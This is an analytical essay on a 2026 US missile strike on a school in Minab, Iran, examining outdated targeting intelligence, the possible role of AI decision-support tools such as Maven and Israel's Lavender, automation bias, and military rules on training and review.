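Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media gave 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children.

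The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Just Security describes footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base the same day and fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. An unnamed American official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, testified that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. The American government has not formally accepted responsibility, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

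The UN mission concluded in its September report that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by the attack on the base (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). That finding doesn't mean anyone knew it was a school. The mission found recklessness in verifying the target, which it called "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*), and reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

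So the missile probably went where its planners sent it, and the mistake lay in what they believed about the building. The press has reported four failures that could explain this belief:

| Reported failure | Source of the report | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Bloomberg | Regular updating, with the date of the last check on display |
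| An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but nobody planning the strike saw the note | Los Angeles Times | Connected databases |
| Staff ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence | Three sources who spoke to CNN | Commanders who allow time for the check and insist on it |
| Reviewers may not have compared new satellite images with old ones | Military experts who spoke to Semafor | A required comparison, and analysts trained to make it |

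The accounts do not fully agree. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, says the targeting software issued alerts to re-verify the intelligence. If the reviewers received those alerts, they did have a reason to doubt the target. The reviewers and the people who ignored the alerts may have been different people. CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the motive for ignoring the alerts.

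### Whether AI contributed

Software could have proposed the school as a target, or carried an old database entry into the strike plan so smoothly that nobody stopped to look at it. It may also have had no part in this strike, even though it was used elsewhere that day.

According to The New York Times, American investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Their conclusion is unpublished. Semafor's sources blamed people, while officials cited in other press reports, which O'Connor summarises, mention over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. At about the same time, US Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had a role, citing the investigation.

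Palantir and Anthropic both have a stake in whether AI is blamed for the strike. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. Neither statement settles whether AI contributed, and a human who makes the final decision can still show automation bias.

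If the report about the alerts is right, the staff accepted an incorrect entry but dismissed a valid warning, and both may have come from the same program. Excessive trust in the software therefore does not fully explain their mistakes. Training officers to be more suspicious of machines in general might have made them less likely to heed the warning. They needed to recognise that the alert was about the age of the evidence, and they needed time to act on it.

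A record like the Vincennes's data tapes would show what the software displayed, who opened the alert and how long each reviewer spent on the target. Investigators could then tell whether an officer never saw the alert or saw it and carried on. Without such a record, outsiders have only the recollections of anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect a colleague or a program.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have meanwhile made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Officials say that Maven does not select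 or remove targets by itself, and it still can't correct the military's main databases.

These checks should find civilian sites such as a school with a website. But reviewers may start to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military, much as many of the Berlin students relied on an alarm that stayed silent. Reviewers would need practice with civilian buildings that Maven fails to flag and with ones it flags correctly. More alerts will also achieve little if staff ignore them for the same reason as before.

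### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

Reports from Israel's war in Gaza describe far shorter reviews. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining why it had chosen each person.

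One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. If 10% were wrong, 100 of those people would not be militants. Confirming their sex would reveal only the errors where Lavender had flagged a woman.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account against records of the approvals. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since a written rule can require an independent examination even if a tired officer on a busy shift only glances at the target. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer's recollection, and nobody has published a measurement of how long reviews usually took.

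Even if the officers are right, the episode is not clear evidence of automation bias. Officers who are allowed to adopt a list and whose superiors are waiting for targets may approve names they have doubts about. The Israeli experiment did not include this pressure. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reports from Gaza as a case study and argue that such systems can constrain or exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their concern covers speed and system errors as well as bias, so it does not depend on officers trusting the machine too much.

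### What the rules say about training

Three sets of rules or negotiations bear on how armed forces should prepare people to use these systems.

| | Status | Training | Separate decision-support software |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version | Binding within the Pentagon | Operators and commanders must understand a weapon's functions and limits | Appears to fall outside |
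| Political Declaration of 2023 | Voluntary | Users and approvers should learn a system's limits and how to reduce automation bias | Included |
| UN weapons talks | Text still to be drafted | Undecided | Not the subject of the talks |

Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training and procedures that prepare them for how a system behaves in realistic conditions, but it does not set out how to counter automation bias. The directive covers software inside a weapon that points out targets to an operator, as Patriot's does. Maven is a separate program that helps people plan strikes with many different weapons, so the directive appears not to cover it, though the same officer might use both.

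The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, addresses the problem more directly. It explicitly covers decision-support systems and calls for states to train both the people who operate military AI and those who approve its use. The second group would include a commander who sees only the final list of targets. But the declaration leaves each state to decide what the training contains and whether it has worked.

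Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft them, and it is undecided whether they will be legally binding. A system that recommends a target to a person is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how quickly the person approves. Dorsey and Bo argue that regulators have paid comparatively little attention to such systems because people see them as merely helping humans decide. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) point to another neglected use of AI, advising governments on whether to go to war.

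The law of armed conflict applies regardless of the software a force uses. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That duty could justify training officers to check the age of their evidence, but it does not specify a course or a pass mark. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision-support systems, such as presuming a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed threshold would leave less to a hurried officer's discretion, but it would not have helped at Minab if the planners believed that the building contained no civilians.

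Neither the directive nor the declaration provides for outside inspectors or requires a force to publish how often its trained officers catch wrong recommendations. A force could truthfully report that all its reviewers had completed a course on automation bias even if they approved every wrong target they reviewed. An exercise with seeded errors, run at wartime speed, would expose this, but no state appears to publish results from one. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

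### Whether institutions matter more than training

Much of the press reporting on Minab supports the view that an officer's training matters less than the institution around the officer. A trained reviewer can't read a note in a system that isn't connected to their own, and may have no authority to delay the strike even if they see an alert.

Decisions made long before the war may also have removed a check. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Current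 and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. This is informed opinion, and some of them may have been defending their own work, but mapping civilians around a naval base could plausibly reveal a school.

The argument also concerns orders that reward speed. O'Connor quotes Cooper praising AI tools in March for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, while Iran continued to fight. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. An officer whose superiors count targets struck has a reason to approve strikes quickly, and nobody counts the wrong strikes an officer prevents by taking longer.

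Speed matters more against mobile targets than fixed ones. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, so a second look can mean losing it. Buildings don't move, so they can be checked in advance. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per site, 20 reviewers could have checked 1,000 sites in just over two days, before the war and without delaying any strikes. For fixed targets, the shortage of time may therefore have come more from planning and staffing than from the enemy.

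Responsibility also spreads out when many people handle a target. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the wrong targets they examine. If each checks every target without relying on the others, and their errors are independent, one wrong target in eight gets through. If the second and third approve targets without checking because they assume the first has done so, half get through, even though the file shows three approvals. Erskine and Miller add that people who see AI as increasingly human may imagine that it can bear responsibility, and so feel less responsible themselves.

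Training is still useful. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. A procedure can require someone to challenge an assumption, but that person must know what to look for. They also need time to check. For example, untrained reviewers might catch 25% of wrong targets when they have time and trained reviewers 75%, but neither group would catch any without it.

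| Wrong targets caught | Time to check one target in five | Time to check every target |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained reviewers | 5% | 25% |
| Trained reviewers | 15% | 75% |

Training alone raises the share from 5% to 15%, time alone raises it to 25%, and the two together raise it to 75%. With different figures, training could matter more than time, but each would still help more when combined with the other. An army wastes most of its reviewers' training if it gives them only 20 seconds per target.

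Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about AI in decisions to use force, likewise treats education, the habit of challenging assumptions, and institutions as reinforcing one another. The institutional checks include audit trails, which record who decided what, and the views of other agencies and allied intelligence services. An ally with its own photographs of Minab could have noticed the school even if every American system relied on the same database.

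Lewis thinks the largest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without an assessment of past strikes, a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse, and its reviewers can't learn from their mistakes. An official told the Associated Press, in a reconstruction The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July, that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site. The military still delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officers preparing for the next campaign therefore have no official account of the error to study, whereas Patriot crews have at least been able to train on the shootdowns of 2003.

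Staff reductions could gradually weaken the skills that reviewers need. Analysts who spent months comparing photographs learned what a converted building looks like, and perhaps which databases tend to be out of date. If 20 people now do the work of 2,000, far fewer get that experience. Current reviewers may draw on experience from before Maven, so the effect might not appear until they leave.

The best evidence that such skills decline comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Nobody has published a similar comparison for military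 analysts.

A force could test its analysts on old cases without Maven every six months and watch whether their scores fall. The tests would also give them some of the practice they have lost. Commanders would have to release analysts from other work, which is easier in peacetime than during a campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day.
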